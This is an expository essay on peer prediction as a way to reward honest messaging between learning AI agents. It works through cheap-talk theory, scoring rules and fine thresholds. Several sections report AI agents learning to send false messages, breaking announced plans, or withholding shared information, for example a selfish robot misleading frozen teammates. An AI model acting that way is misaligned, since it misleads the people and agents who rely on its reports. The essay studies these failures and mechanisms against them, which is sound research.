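# Peer Prediction for Honest Communication Between Learning AI Agents

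## Why learning agents send false messages

Peer prediction rewards agents for information that nobody can verify. An agent's reward depends on how well its report predicts what another agent reports or does. Economists introduced the method in 2005 to get honest reports from people. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to programs that learn by reward and send each other messages while they work. These programs can sometimes earn more reward by misinforming a partner than by informing it. How to make honesty more rewarding for them depends on why dishonesty is rewarded, and on what "honest" means for a message between two programs.

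### Hunters on a grid

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes something, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The designer sets the reward, and the agent learns the policy through training. If false messages bring more reward than true ones, training makes false messages more likely. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the agent has no concept of deceit.

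In a standard test task, three hunters search a square grid for one prey. *Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023) uses a version with simple rules. Each hunter sees only the cells near it and loses 0.05 for every step it takes. On reaching the prey, it receives 1/m, where m is the number of hunters that have got there. Researchers call this situation partial observation because no hunter sees the whole grid. Each hunter has a private signal, which is something it has observed and the others have not. At every step, before anyone moves, each hunter can send the others a message without losing any reward.

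Hunters that share their sightings find the prey in fewer steps, but they also split the reward. If the catch gives a single reward of 1, a hunter that arrives alone gets all of it, while a hunter that arrives with both companions gets a third. The difference is larger than the penalty for thirteen steps of searching, so a hunter that has spotted the prey in the north-east corner has a reason to send its companions south-west with a false message.

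How the companions should respond to that message depends on what they expect from its sender, and the sender's best choice depends on what it expects from them. Game theorists analyze such situations using the concept of an equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines it in the usual way, as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player. Ohsawa notes that agents' total reward at equilibrium is generally lower than the most they could collect together, and connects the shortfall to each agent knowing things the others do not.

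### Why a costless message loses its listeners

Economists speak of cheap talk when a message costs nothing to send and touches nobody's payoff except through what the listener then does. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such messages can carry when the two sides want different things. A sender knows a number, and a receiver who does not know it takes an action that matters to both. In the version that Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use for testing language models, the number ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the payoffs for an action a are:

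- receiver: −(a − ω)²
- sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The receiver wants to choose exactly ω, but the sender wants it to choose ω + b. For example, a hunter might know how far east the prey is and want its companion to overshoot. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches terms from game theory with terms from reinforcement learning, equates this bias b with the gap between two agents' reward functions.

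Suppose the receiver believes whatever number it hears. The sender then reports ω + b. Once the receiver learns this, it subtracts b, so the sender adds 2b, the receiver subtracts 2b, and so on. Exact reports therefore never settle, but coarse messages can. With b = 0.12, the sender can say "low" when the prey is between 0 and 0.26 and "high" when it is above that, and the receiver goes to the middle of the interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose prey is at 0.26 wants the receiver at 0.38, halfway between those two points, so it has no preference between the words. Senders with prey below 0.26 prefer "low" and those with prey above it prefer "high", so none of them gains by lying.

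The same indifference must hold at every boundary, so each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. N intervals fit into the range only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 therefore allows at most seven intervals, 0.04 allows four, and 0.12 allows two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, and the message gives the receiver no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria have this interval form under much more general conditions. They also proved that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals.

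The single-interval case is called the babbling equilibrium. The sender's message does not depend on what it saw, and the receiver acts the same way whatever it hears. Neither can escape alone, because a sender that becomes truthful is ignored, and a receiver that starts listening hears only noise. Sobel (2019) points out in *Lying and Deception in Games* that cheap-talk games always have such an equilibrium, even when the players want the same thing. False messages can therefore do damage even after they stop, because the hunters no longer listen and each goes back to searching the grid on its own.

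These results describe players who already know what to expect of each other. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) instead studies a sender that learns. It keeps a running estimate of what each message has earned in each state and favours the messages with the best record. When sender and receiver want the same thing, every stable outcome in the baseline setting delivers at least 98% of the gain that full disclosure would bring. The paper proves that when the sender is biased, no outcome is stable, not even the interval equilibria. In simulations, the biased sender used a single message for the highest states. For each lower state, it kept switching to the message used for the state just above, so the meanings of messages kept shifting in endless cycles.

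Yet those drifting messages stayed highly informative, and both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium of the classical model. This outcome is better than babbling, but it depends on the strong assumption that the receiver always knows the sender's current habits. A hunter learning at the same speed as its companions lacks this knowledge.

### Three senses of honesty

The inflating sender's messages are false at face value but still useful, so honesty needs more than one term. Sobel starts from a message's accepted meaning, which is that the state belongs to some set. The message is a lie if the true state is outside the set, true if the state is inside it, and the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. None of these definitions depends on the receiver, but deception does, because a sender deceives when its message leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth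 than another available message would have. A lie need not deceive if everyone expects it, and a receiver that ignores messages cannot be deceived.

For learning agents it helps to keep three properties apart.

- A message is *literal* if what it states equals what the sender observed, read in the code the receiver uses.
- It is *recoverable* if the receiver can work back from it to the observation, by whatever rule.
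- It is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that the sender observed.

If a hunter sees the prey's exact cell but reports only "The prey is in the eastern half", its message is literal but incomplete. The interval equilibria consist of messages like this. Sobel shows that a biased sender in Sobel and Crawford's game can stick to true statements in any equilibrium but cannot always tell the whole truth. Ohsawa sets a stricter standard for learning agents, requiring messages to be both literal and complete. An agent is truthful when z = h, where z is the message and h is the sender's internal state, the network's entire summary of what it has seen.

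Three simple agents show that an agent can have one of these properties without the others. The prey is either west or east with equal probability. A hunter sees which side the prey is on with probability λ and otherwise sees nothing, then sends a one-bit message.

Suppose first that a hunter always knows the correct side and always sends the opposite. Every message is a lie, and a companion that believes it goes the wrong way every time, but one that knows the habit goes the other way and loses nothing. Sobel proves that relabelling all the messages in an equilibrium gives another equilibrium, so a code like this can be stable. If every receiver reads "west" as east, the hunter's messages count as literal, because the definition refers to the code in use.

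A hunter that never sends anything tells no lies. It also gives its companions nothing to recover. (Silence is informative only from a hunter that would have spoken had it seen something.)

A hunter that sends a random bit when it has seen nothing will match the prey's true side half the time, but a correct guess is still not a report of an observation. Its companions cannot tell guesses from sightings, so its honest bits become less useful too. If it sees the prey with probability λ and tells the truth whenever it does, its bit is right with probability λ + (1 − λ)/2, or 75% of the time when λ is one half. With a separate signal for "I saw nothing", its companions could be certain in half of all cases and would know to search for themselves in the rest. Ohsawa gives a small example game in which an agent ends up with both bad habits, sending the opposite when it knows the state and a random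 bit when it does not. A companion that reversed every bit from this agent would be right 75% of the time, as often as with the hunter that is honest about its sightings.

| Agent | Literal? | Recoverable? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends the opposite | No | Yes, if the receiver knows the habit | Yes, with everything reversed |
| Always silent | Makes no claim | No | No |
| Truthful about sightings, random bit otherwise | Only when it has seen the prey | In part | No, it hides that it saw nothing |

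From here on, an honest message is one that states the sender's private signal as it is, in the code the receiver uses.

### A robot team with one selfish member

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) is the classic demonstration that reward alone can produce false messages. The researchers trained teams of agents on grids to share what they saw through a neural network that passes messages between neighbours. In two of the tasks, six agents had to cover all the free cells as fast as possible, and each earned reward for every cell it reached first. In another, sixteen agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other. The researchers then replaced one team member with an agent that learned to maximize only its own reward, while the other agents' policies stayed frozen.

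Being able to send messages raised this agent's return by 128% and 229% in the two coverage tasks and by 112% in the path-finding task, compared with the same kind of agent on a muted channel. In the plain coverage task, its average return rose from 45.5 to 103.7, while its teammates' average fell from 58.6 to 45.6. It received no reward for misleading anyone. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages. On an example from the plain coverage task, the decoder scored 0.82 for a cooperative agent and 0.29 for the selfish one, and the maps reconstructed from the selfish agent's messages showed coverage that did not match the truth. Because the decoder had learned only from cooperative agents, the low score shows that the messages were false in the team's code, though a decoder trained on the selfish agent's messages might still have learned to read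 them.

The advantage disappeared when the agents were not competing for the same cells. It also disappeared when the teammates could resume learning. The selfish agent's return in the plain coverage task then fell to 32.9, below its return without messages. Manipulation had worked so well because the frozen teammates could not learn to ignore the messages.

### Language models as biased advisers

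The selfish robot learned its messages from the payoffs of a particular game, whereas language models learn their habits from text and human feedback, so it is less obvious that these models will exploit a listener. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role in the game with bias b. Each model received the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. The test used five levels of bias and 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt, for a total of 39,569 calls.

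The models added their bias b to the true number ω and reported the sum, which is hardly how senders behave in the classical theory. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure), the informativeness of their messages fell from 0.96 at the smallest positive bias to 0.82 at the largest, whereas the most informative equilibrium would give 0.53 and 0.18. (These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which too often ignored the required format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

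The messages were literally false, but the true state could be recovered from them almost fully. A receiver that had seen enough past messages could subtract the bias, while one that took the number at face value would respond exactly as the sender wanted. The test used the first kind of receiver, a statistical decoder fitted to pairs of messages and states. Against such a decoder, the sender does worse by being vague. At a bias of 0.12, it loses about 0.050 on average with the two-interval strategy and 0.014 with a decodable report. Some of the models could have used the interval strategy. When the prompt supplied the right number of intervals, the strongest model stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages. As its authors acknowledge, the experiment leaves open what these models would do with a receiver they could fool.

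A consistent falsehood can even be harmless to everyone. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents each wrote a private plan, announced an action publicly, and then acted, over ten rounds of six games. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke their announcements 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 at the equilibrium where everyone orders the expensive dish. Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke their announcements almost as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00, so the rate of false announcements revealed very little about the harm.

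That rate was not fixed for any model, and across the six games it ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans, so the agents had not simply changed their minds. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a game about sustaining a shared environment, where 44% of stated intentions turned out false when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when they did. These percentages compare what an agent announced with what it did a turn later, so they may include some honest changes of plan.

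### Withholding when sharing is free

A channel can fail even when the agents have no conflict of interest. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built such a setting in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of one language model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed several pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory listed who held what. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. The only weakness in the incentives was that helping did not change an agent's own payoff.

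OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that a simple scripted policy completed, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. To diagnose the failures, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request truthfully on the agents' behalf, o3 rose to 95%, so it was able to request information and use it. When the system made the requests and left the agents to answer them, o3 scored 15%. The game gave the agents nothing to bargain over, but o3 described one piece of information in its private reasoning as "a great bargaining chip". All eight models tested date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest models, but the same method of diagnosis can be applied to them.

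The split is not entirely clean, because automating requests evidently changed how o3-mini behaved as well as isolating one part of its behavior. At baseline, the model answered 95% of requests truthfully and reached half of the ceiling, but with automated requests it dropped to 17%. The evidence of withholding is stronger for o3, because a small bonus for each piece of information truthfully shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled the number of tasks its group completed.

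### Counting the bits in a promise

Measuring the information in each message helps distinguish messages that reliably say the opposite of what an agent will do from messages that reveal nothing, which counting lies cannot do. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) calculated how much an agent's message reduces uncertainty about its next action, given what both players have just done. The agent can only cooperate or defect, so a message can carry at most one bit of information about that action. The agents were copies of Gemma 3 12B playing a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Prompts gave each copy a benevolent, neutral or deceptive character, and one action in ten was flipped at random so that any defection could be an accident.

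Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits of information about the sender's next move, those from neutral agents 0.49, and those from deceptive agents 0.02. The researchers take a value near zero as the mark of a liar, though a liar that always announced the opposite of its next move would score as high as an honest agent. The deceptive agents scored near zero partly because they promised cooperation almost regardless of what they did, in 89% of the rounds when they defected and 75% of those when they cooperated. They also defected most of the time, which left little uncertainty for any message to remove.

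How much a false promise earns depends on how its listeners can respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deceived partner can defect in return, and the deceptive agents did poorly. The researchers also ran a four-player game in which agents either harvest a shared resource or clean up so that it keeps growing, and no agent can exclude a cheat. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round when nobody could send messages and 7.13 when everyone could, while the other agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. The deceptive agent had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. Because its prompt told it to deceive, the experiment shows how much false promises can earn but not whether training would produce them.

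## Scoring one agent's report against another's

A designer who could check the prey's position after every hunt could easily discourage false messages by deducting reward for each one. Peer prediction works without that check. Its math comes from the easier problem of how to pay a weather forecaster so that she announces the probability she really believes. That problem is easier because we eventually see what the weather was.

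### Paying a forecaster

Paying a forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that then occurs can reward her for exaggerating. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. If she announces 70%, she earns 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't, which averages 0.58. If she announces 100%, she earns 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, which averages 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this scheme the linear score and show that it can reward dishonest forecasts despite its intuitive appeal.

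A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who announces her true belief can expect at least as high a score as with any other announcement. It is strictly proper if every other announcement earns less on average. Two of the oldest strictly proper rules are:

- the logarithmic rule, which pays ln p, where p is the probability she gave to what happened
- the quadratic rule, which pays 2p minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in her forecast

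Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the quadratic rule to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and the logarithmic rule to a 1952 article by I. J. Good. (They write scores as penalties, so their signs are reversed. Here a higher score is always better.)

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is q and announces p has an expected score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero at p = q and negative when p is above q. Her expected score is therefore highest when she announces q, the probability she believes.

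Under the quadratic rule, her average score is q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)². Her report affects only the last term, a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between her report p and her belief q. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% scores 0.58 on average and reporting 100% scores only 0.40. The logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence more severely, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

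### Replacing the weather with another agent

A forecast of rain can wait for the rain, but a review of a restaurant has no such event to wait for. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which *Management Science* published in 2005, proposed using another reviewer's report instead. In the terms of sender and verifier, the procedure is:

1. The sender reports its private signal.
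2. A central scorer works out, by Bayes' rule, how likely each possible report from the verifier is if the sender's report is true. This is the forecast.
3. The verifier reports its own signal, without having seen the sender's report.
4. The scorer applies a strictly proper rule to the forecast and the verifier's actual report, and pays the sender the result.

The sender never has to state a probability. It only has to report what it saw, and the scorer does the rest. (In Ohsawa's version for learning agents, the verifier's action takes the place of its report.)

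Suppose neither agent can see the result of a fair coin flip, but each gets a private signal, heads or tails, that is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent. The signals match when both are right, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or when both are wrong, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A sender that saw heads should therefore expect an honest verifier to report heads with probability 0.68. The scorer uses the same calculation to convert the sender's report of "heads" into a forecast of the verifier's report, 68% heads and 32% tails. Under the logarithmic rule, the sender gets ln 0.68 ≈ −0.386 if the verifier's report matches its own and ln 0.32 ≈ −1.139 if it does not.

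| What the sender reports | Chance of a match | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What it saw | 0.68 | −0.627 |
| The opposite | 0.32 | −0.898 |
| Heads or tails at random | 0.50 | −0.763 |

Honest reports score 0.271 more than lies on average. Under the quadratic rule, honest reports average 0.565 and lies 0.306, a gap of 0.259. A single score is weak evidence of honesty, because an honest sender gets the worse result 32% of the time. Miller and colleagues worry that human raters would blame their honesty for such bad luck. They suggest scoring each report against several verifiers and paying the average, which makes the payments vary less.

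The last row of the table applies to the hunter that sends a random bit when it has seen nothing. Suppose its code had a third word for "I saw nothing". The scorer would turn that word into a forecast of 50% for each side, and the hunter would score ln 0.5 = −0.693 against a verifier that always has a signal. That is better than the −0.763 it gets by sending a random bit, so the score can reward an agent for reporting its ignorance if the code has a word for it.

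In the coin example, a plain bonus for matching reports would also favour honesty, but it stops working when one answer is much more common than the other. Miller and colleagues describe a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, so a bonus for agreement gives her a reason to hide her complaint. Peer prediction turns her complaint into a forecast that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, which is what she believes. It would turn false praise into a forecast of 71%, which she considers too high. Her average logarithmic score is −0.69 for the complaint and −0.75 for the praise.

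### What the argument needs

Miller and colleagues prove that payments of this kind make honest reporting a strict equilibrium, meaning that an agent that departs from it alone does strictly worse. The argument rests on five premises:

1. The sender's signal is related to the verifier's.
2. The scorer knows how they are related.
3. The agents share the scorer's prior, that is, its beliefs about states and signals before anyone observes anything.
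4. The verifier reports honestly.
5. The sender cares only about its average score.

The first three assumptions ensure that each signal leads the sender to a different forecast of the verifier's signal, and that the scorer assigns exactly that forecast to the honest report. The fourth ensures that the forecast also holds for the verifier's report. A strictly proper scoring rule then gives the honest report the highest average score, and the sender tries only to maximize that score under the fifth assumption.

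**Related signals.** If the verifier's signal were unrelated to the sender's, the scorer would forecast 50% whatever the sender reported, and every report would earn −0.693. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) notes that honesty can be a strict equilibrium only if the signals are related. A verifier that usually sees tails when the sender sees heads is just as useful as one that usually agrees with the sender, as long as the scorer knows this. Miller and colleagues show that when two raters judge the same product, their signals are unrelated only by coincidence. It is less safe to assume a relation between the signals of two hunters in opposite corners of a grid, since one may have seen nothing that bears on the other's sighting.

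If the scorer is wrong about how the agents' signals are related, a false report can score higher than an honest one. Suppose the prey is in the east 90% of the time, but the scorer assumes an even split. Signals are right 80% of the time, as before. A hunter whose signal is "west" is probably wrong, and it should expect its companion to report east with probability 0.62. But if it reports "west", the scorer forecasts a 68% chance that the companion will report west too. The hunter therefore averages −0.850 for the honest report and −0.676 for a false "east". When the scorer uses the correct base rate, the honest report scores higher again, averaging −0.666 against −0.739 for the false one.

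Miller and colleagues propose estimating these probabilities from a site's rating history when that history is long. This helps only if the old ratings were honest. Schoenebeck and Yu list the need for full knowledge of the prior as a main limitation of the 2005 mechanism. Their own design instead learns the relation from reports on many similar tasks.

**The method assumes a common prior.** The hunter chooses its report by the score it expects, so the same arithmetic applies if the scorer has the right base rate and the hunter has the wrong one. A hunter whose prior puts the prey in the east 90% of the time expects a higher score for reporting "east" when it has seen the prey in the west. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters state their prior beliefs too, preferably before they try the product. Later mechanisms relax the assumption in other ways.

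Extra private information causes a similar problem. Miller and colleagues take an example from the economist Canice Prendergast, in which an employee has a view of a business plan and also a hint of what the boss thinks of it. If the boss is the verifier, the hint helps the employee predict the boss's report, so the employee shades their own report towards the boss's view. No scoring function can elicit the employee's own view alone. Miller and colleagues propose asking about more things separately, so that the sender can also report whatever they know about the verifier.

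Honest reporting is the sender's best strategy if the verifier is honest, but it may not be otherwise. If the verifier reverses its reports, the averages in the table swap and a sender that lies earns −0.627. If the verifier reports at random, every report earns −0.763 on average, so the sender has no reason to prefer one. If the verifier always says "heads", then "heads" is the sender's best report whatever it saw, which makes an uninformative equilibrium possible.

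Reporting in sequence can also remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose ten agents report in turn and each is verified by the next. The tenth has no verifier and so no reason to be honest. The ninth then cannot count on the tenth to report honestly, so it loses its own incentive, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the last three agents in a ring. These three report without seeing each other's reports, and the scorer checks the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth, and the tenth against the eighth.

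**No other interests.** Peer prediction assumes that agents care only about their average score. Learning agents meet part of this assumption by construction, because training maximises average reward. People who dislike risk do not, so Miller and colleagues suggest paying them in lottery tickets. It is harder to ensure that agents have no stake in what the receiver does. The hunters in the previous section lie because of what the receiver does next, and a peer-prediction score does not remove that motive.

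### When the sender has a stake in the decision

If a false report in the coin example brings the sender an extra 0.30 through the receiver's response, lying yields −0.898 + 0.30 = −0.598. Honesty still yields −0.627, so the sender lies. It will lie whenever the gain from being believed exceeds 0.271.

Miller and colleagues respond by multiplying every score by a constant α. A strictly proper rule stays strictly proper, and the gap between honesty and lying becomes 0.271α, so a larger α strengthens the incentive to be honest. They use the same constant to encourage effort. Looking at the signal raises the sender's average score from −0.763 to −0.627 before scaling, so if the effort of looking lowers the sender's payoff by 0.05, any α above about 0.37 makes it worthwhile. Because α sets both incentives, a value large enough to overwhelm a conflict of interest may also make agents put too much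 effort into observing.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, cancels the expert's stake in the decision instead of outweighing it. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is above some threshold, and the hall's owner will pay the forecaster a kickback if the ceremony moves. If the mayor knows that the kickback is worth 0.2, she can pay the forecaster a proper score and deduct 0.2 whenever the forecast sends the ceremony indoors. The forecaster's total income is then just the proper score, so honesty is optimal again. Boutilier shows that every payment scheme that restores honesty has this form, a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. If the mayor knows the benefit only roughly, she cannot in general guarantee an honest forecast, but she can limit how far it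 will be from what the forecaster believes.

Small lies lower the forecaster's expected score very little. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 50% and the forecaster's true belief is 45%. Announcing a little over 50% changes the decision, but under the quadratic rule it lowers her expected score by only about 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, so almost any kickback is enough. The sender in the coin example can't tell a small lie, because it must either report its signal or reverse it. A hunter that reports an exact position can shift it by one cell, which may well lower its score much less than naming the wrong side of the grid. Boutilier's remedy is to curve the score more sharply near the thresholds where decisions change.

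### Who pays for the scores

Logarithmic scores are always negative, so using them directly as rewards would penalize every agent. Adding a constant makes the rewards positive without changing anyone's incentives, but someone still has to fund them. Miller and colleagues add each agent's score to its own reward and subtract it from one other agent's, so the rewards sum to zero.

The choice of payer matters. In an example with three agents, B is the verifier for A, C for B, and A for C. The next table gives the average net payments when all three are honest and when A always reverses its signal.

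| Agent | Its own score uses reports from | It settles the score of | Net, all honest | Net, A lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | B | 0 | −0.271 |
| B | B and C | C | 0 | +0.271 |
| C | C and A | A | 0 | 0 |

No agent pays a score that depends on its own report. A pays B's score, which depends only on B's and C's reports, so A cannot lower that payment by lying and bears the full loss from its lie. C's score falls because A, its verifier, is lying, but C also collects A's penalty, and the two cancel. An earlier working paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), already included the principle that the payment comes from someone other than the agent whose report the sender has to predict.

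Two agents are too few to fund each other's scores. In the coin example, both would get −0.386 after a match and −1.139 after a mismatch. If each paid the other's score, the payments would always cancel, and neither agent would gain by reporting honestly.

Balanced payments also mean that the agents cannot all gain by colluding, although Miller and colleagues leave open whether a few could gain at the others' expense. An agent with a noisier signal than the rest loses on average, even if it is honest. Someone also has to collect the reports, compute the scores and move the payments. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) points out that peer prediction tacitly assumes a trusted centre for this, and replaces it with cryptography and a self-executing contract on a blockchain. In ordinary training, the program that runs the training can act as the centre.

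### Spot checks, votes and reputations

Spot checks also keep reports honest, but unlike peer prediction, they compare a sample of reports with the truth or with the word of a trusted judge. Suppose a designer checks one coin report in ten and pays 1 if it is right. An honest sender earns 0.08 on average and a liar 0.02, whatever the other agents do. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium.

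Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, for students who grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants as the trusted judges. They compared two schemes that both reward students for agreeing with the assistant on checked essays. On unchecked essays, the first scheme gives a fixed reward and the second uses peer prediction. The first needed fewer checks to make honesty a dominant strategy than the second needed to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone.

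That result depends on assumptions, including that students choose only between high and low effort. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It cites simulations in which effort varies continuously and is already fairly high, and in which peer-prediction scores responded to changes in effort about as well as spot checks on 20% of the tasks. Still, a designer who can check some reports should probably do so, and the designer of a simulated hunt can, because they know where the prey is. The case for peer prediction is strongest where trusted checks are very expensive or impossible.

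A majority vote combines several reports into one answer and doesn't require paying anyone. If a designer does pay agents for siding with the majority, the dissatisfied buyer again expects most others to be satisfied, so she gains by hiding her complaint. Peer prediction pays for each report separately, and the receiver combines them.

An agent's reputation affects how others treat it later. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) distinguishes reputation as a sanction, which discourages cheating, from reputation as a signal of quality, and designs payments for honest feedback used in quality signals. Peer prediction pays for the current report, so it can work between agents that never meet again. Reputation and peer prediction can also be combined, because a seller's reputation is only as reliable as the reviews it is based on, and peer prediction can pay the reviewers to be honest.

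## How large the penalty for a contradicted message must be

Peer prediction keeps a sender honest only if lying lowers the sender's score by more than the sender gains from the lie elsewhere. Ohsawa calculates how large the penalty has to be in the small example game mentioned earlier, where an agent that knows the state profits from its companion's mistake. The game has few enough cases to solve by hand. Solving it for both agents also shows that the penalty has an upper limit when it is paid to the verifier, because a large penalty then gives the verifier a reason to contradict honest messages.

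### Two agents and one coin

Two agents must guess how a fair coin landed. Each sees the coin with probability λ, independently of the other, and otherwise sees nothing. They send each other one bit simultaneously, then both guess. The table gives agent A's reward first.

| | B guesses right | B guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A guesses right | c, c | 1, −1 |
| A guesses wrong | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The constant c is the value of a shared success to each agent. An agent that saw the coin guesses correctly. An agent that saw nothing sends a random bit and guesses the bit the other agent sent.

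Suppose A has seen heads. With probability λ, B has seen heads too and will guess heads whatever A tells it. With probability 1 − λ, B has seen nothing and follows the message, so "heads" earns A a reward of c and "tails" earns it 1. Lying therefore gains A (1 − λ)(1 − c) on average, which is positive whenever c is below 1. With c = λ = 0.5, the gain is 0.25. Ohsawa derives the same quantity, multiplied by the chance λ that A saw the coin at all, as the slope that training follows. Training moves away from honesty from every starting point, so self-play drives the probability of an honest message to zero.

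The two agents' total reward is then

2c[λ² + (1 − λ)²/4],

whereas honest agents would earn

2c[λ² + 2λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)²/4].

The term λ² covers the case where both agents saw the coin. When neither saw it, each follows the other's random bit, and both are right a quarter of the time. The middle term covers the case where exactly one agent saw it. Honesty then makes both guesses right, whereas after a lie one agent gains 1 and the other loses 1, which adds nothing to the total. With c = λ = 0.5, the combined earnings are 0.3125 for lying agents and 0.8125 for honest ones.

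The lower figure depends on receivers continuing to believe liars. A receiver would do better to reverse a liar's bits, as described earlier, or to ignore them. If uninformed agents ignored all messages and guessed at random, the total would be 2c[(1 + λ)/2]², or 0.5625. The lying outcome, which Ohsawa calls an equilibrium, is one only if receivers have to obey the messages. Compared with agents that ignore messages, honesty adds 0.25 to the total rather than 0.5.

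### What the fine has to outweigh

Ohsawa subtracts a penalty β from an agent's reward whenever its companion's guess contradicts its message. This is cruder than the scores in the previous section because it depends only on whether the guess and message match, but that is enough for a fair coin.

There is a more important difference from the original procedure. Miller and colleagues' verifier reports without having seen the sender's report, while this verifier acts after reading it. A companion that knows nothing will therefore confirm anything it is told. If A saw heads and says "tails", only a B that saw the coin for itself will guess heads and trigger the fine. A lie costs λβ on average, and an honest message from an informed sender costs nothing. Honesty pays better when λβ is greater than (1 − λ)(1 − c), which means

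β > (1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ.

With c = 0.5, the condition gives:

| λ, chance of seeing the coin | Average gain from a lie | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.056 |

The threshold rises steeply as λ falls because a poorly informed companion is easier to fool and less likely to catch the lie. At λ = 0.01 it is 49.5, about a hundred times the value of a shared success. This matters for tasks like the hunt, where sightings are rare. In the experiments, Ohsawa set β to 10 after trying 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. β multiplies a logarithmic score, so it can't be compared directly with the values in the table.

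A designer who controls the task reward can also raise c. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts every threshold in the table to a fifth, and at c = 1 an agent gains nothing by lying.

The same reasoning works for any number of possible reports. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, divides the gain from each false report by the expected score it loses. The largest of these ratios is the "critical peer-score scale", and any larger multiplier on the score makes every false report unprofitable. The coin game has only one false report, which gains (1 − λ)(1 − c) and loses λ, so its only ratio is Ohsawa's threshold.

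### The sender must not know who knows

A lie in the coin game earns money exactly when the check fails. The fine deters lying only because A can't tell in advance whether the check will fail. If A could see whether B had looked at the coin, it would lie only when B hadn't, and would never pay a fine, however large β was.

Even a hint about whether B has seen the coin can raise the penalty needed to keep A honest. Suppose A gets a clue that puts B's chance of having seen it at 0.9 half of the time and at 0.1 the other half. The average is still 0.5, but a penalty β just above 0.5 is no longer enough. When the clue puts the chance at 0.1, A lies unless β exceeds 4.5. A designer therefore has to set the penalty for the least informed companion that a sender can recognise, not the average one.

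Hunters on a grid get such clues all the time. In the smaller of Ohsawa's two hunting tasks, three hunters on a five-by-five grid each see only the cell they are standing on. A hunter that has found the prey can be fairly sure that a hunter on another cell doesn't know where the prey is, unless that hunter has worked it out by elimination.

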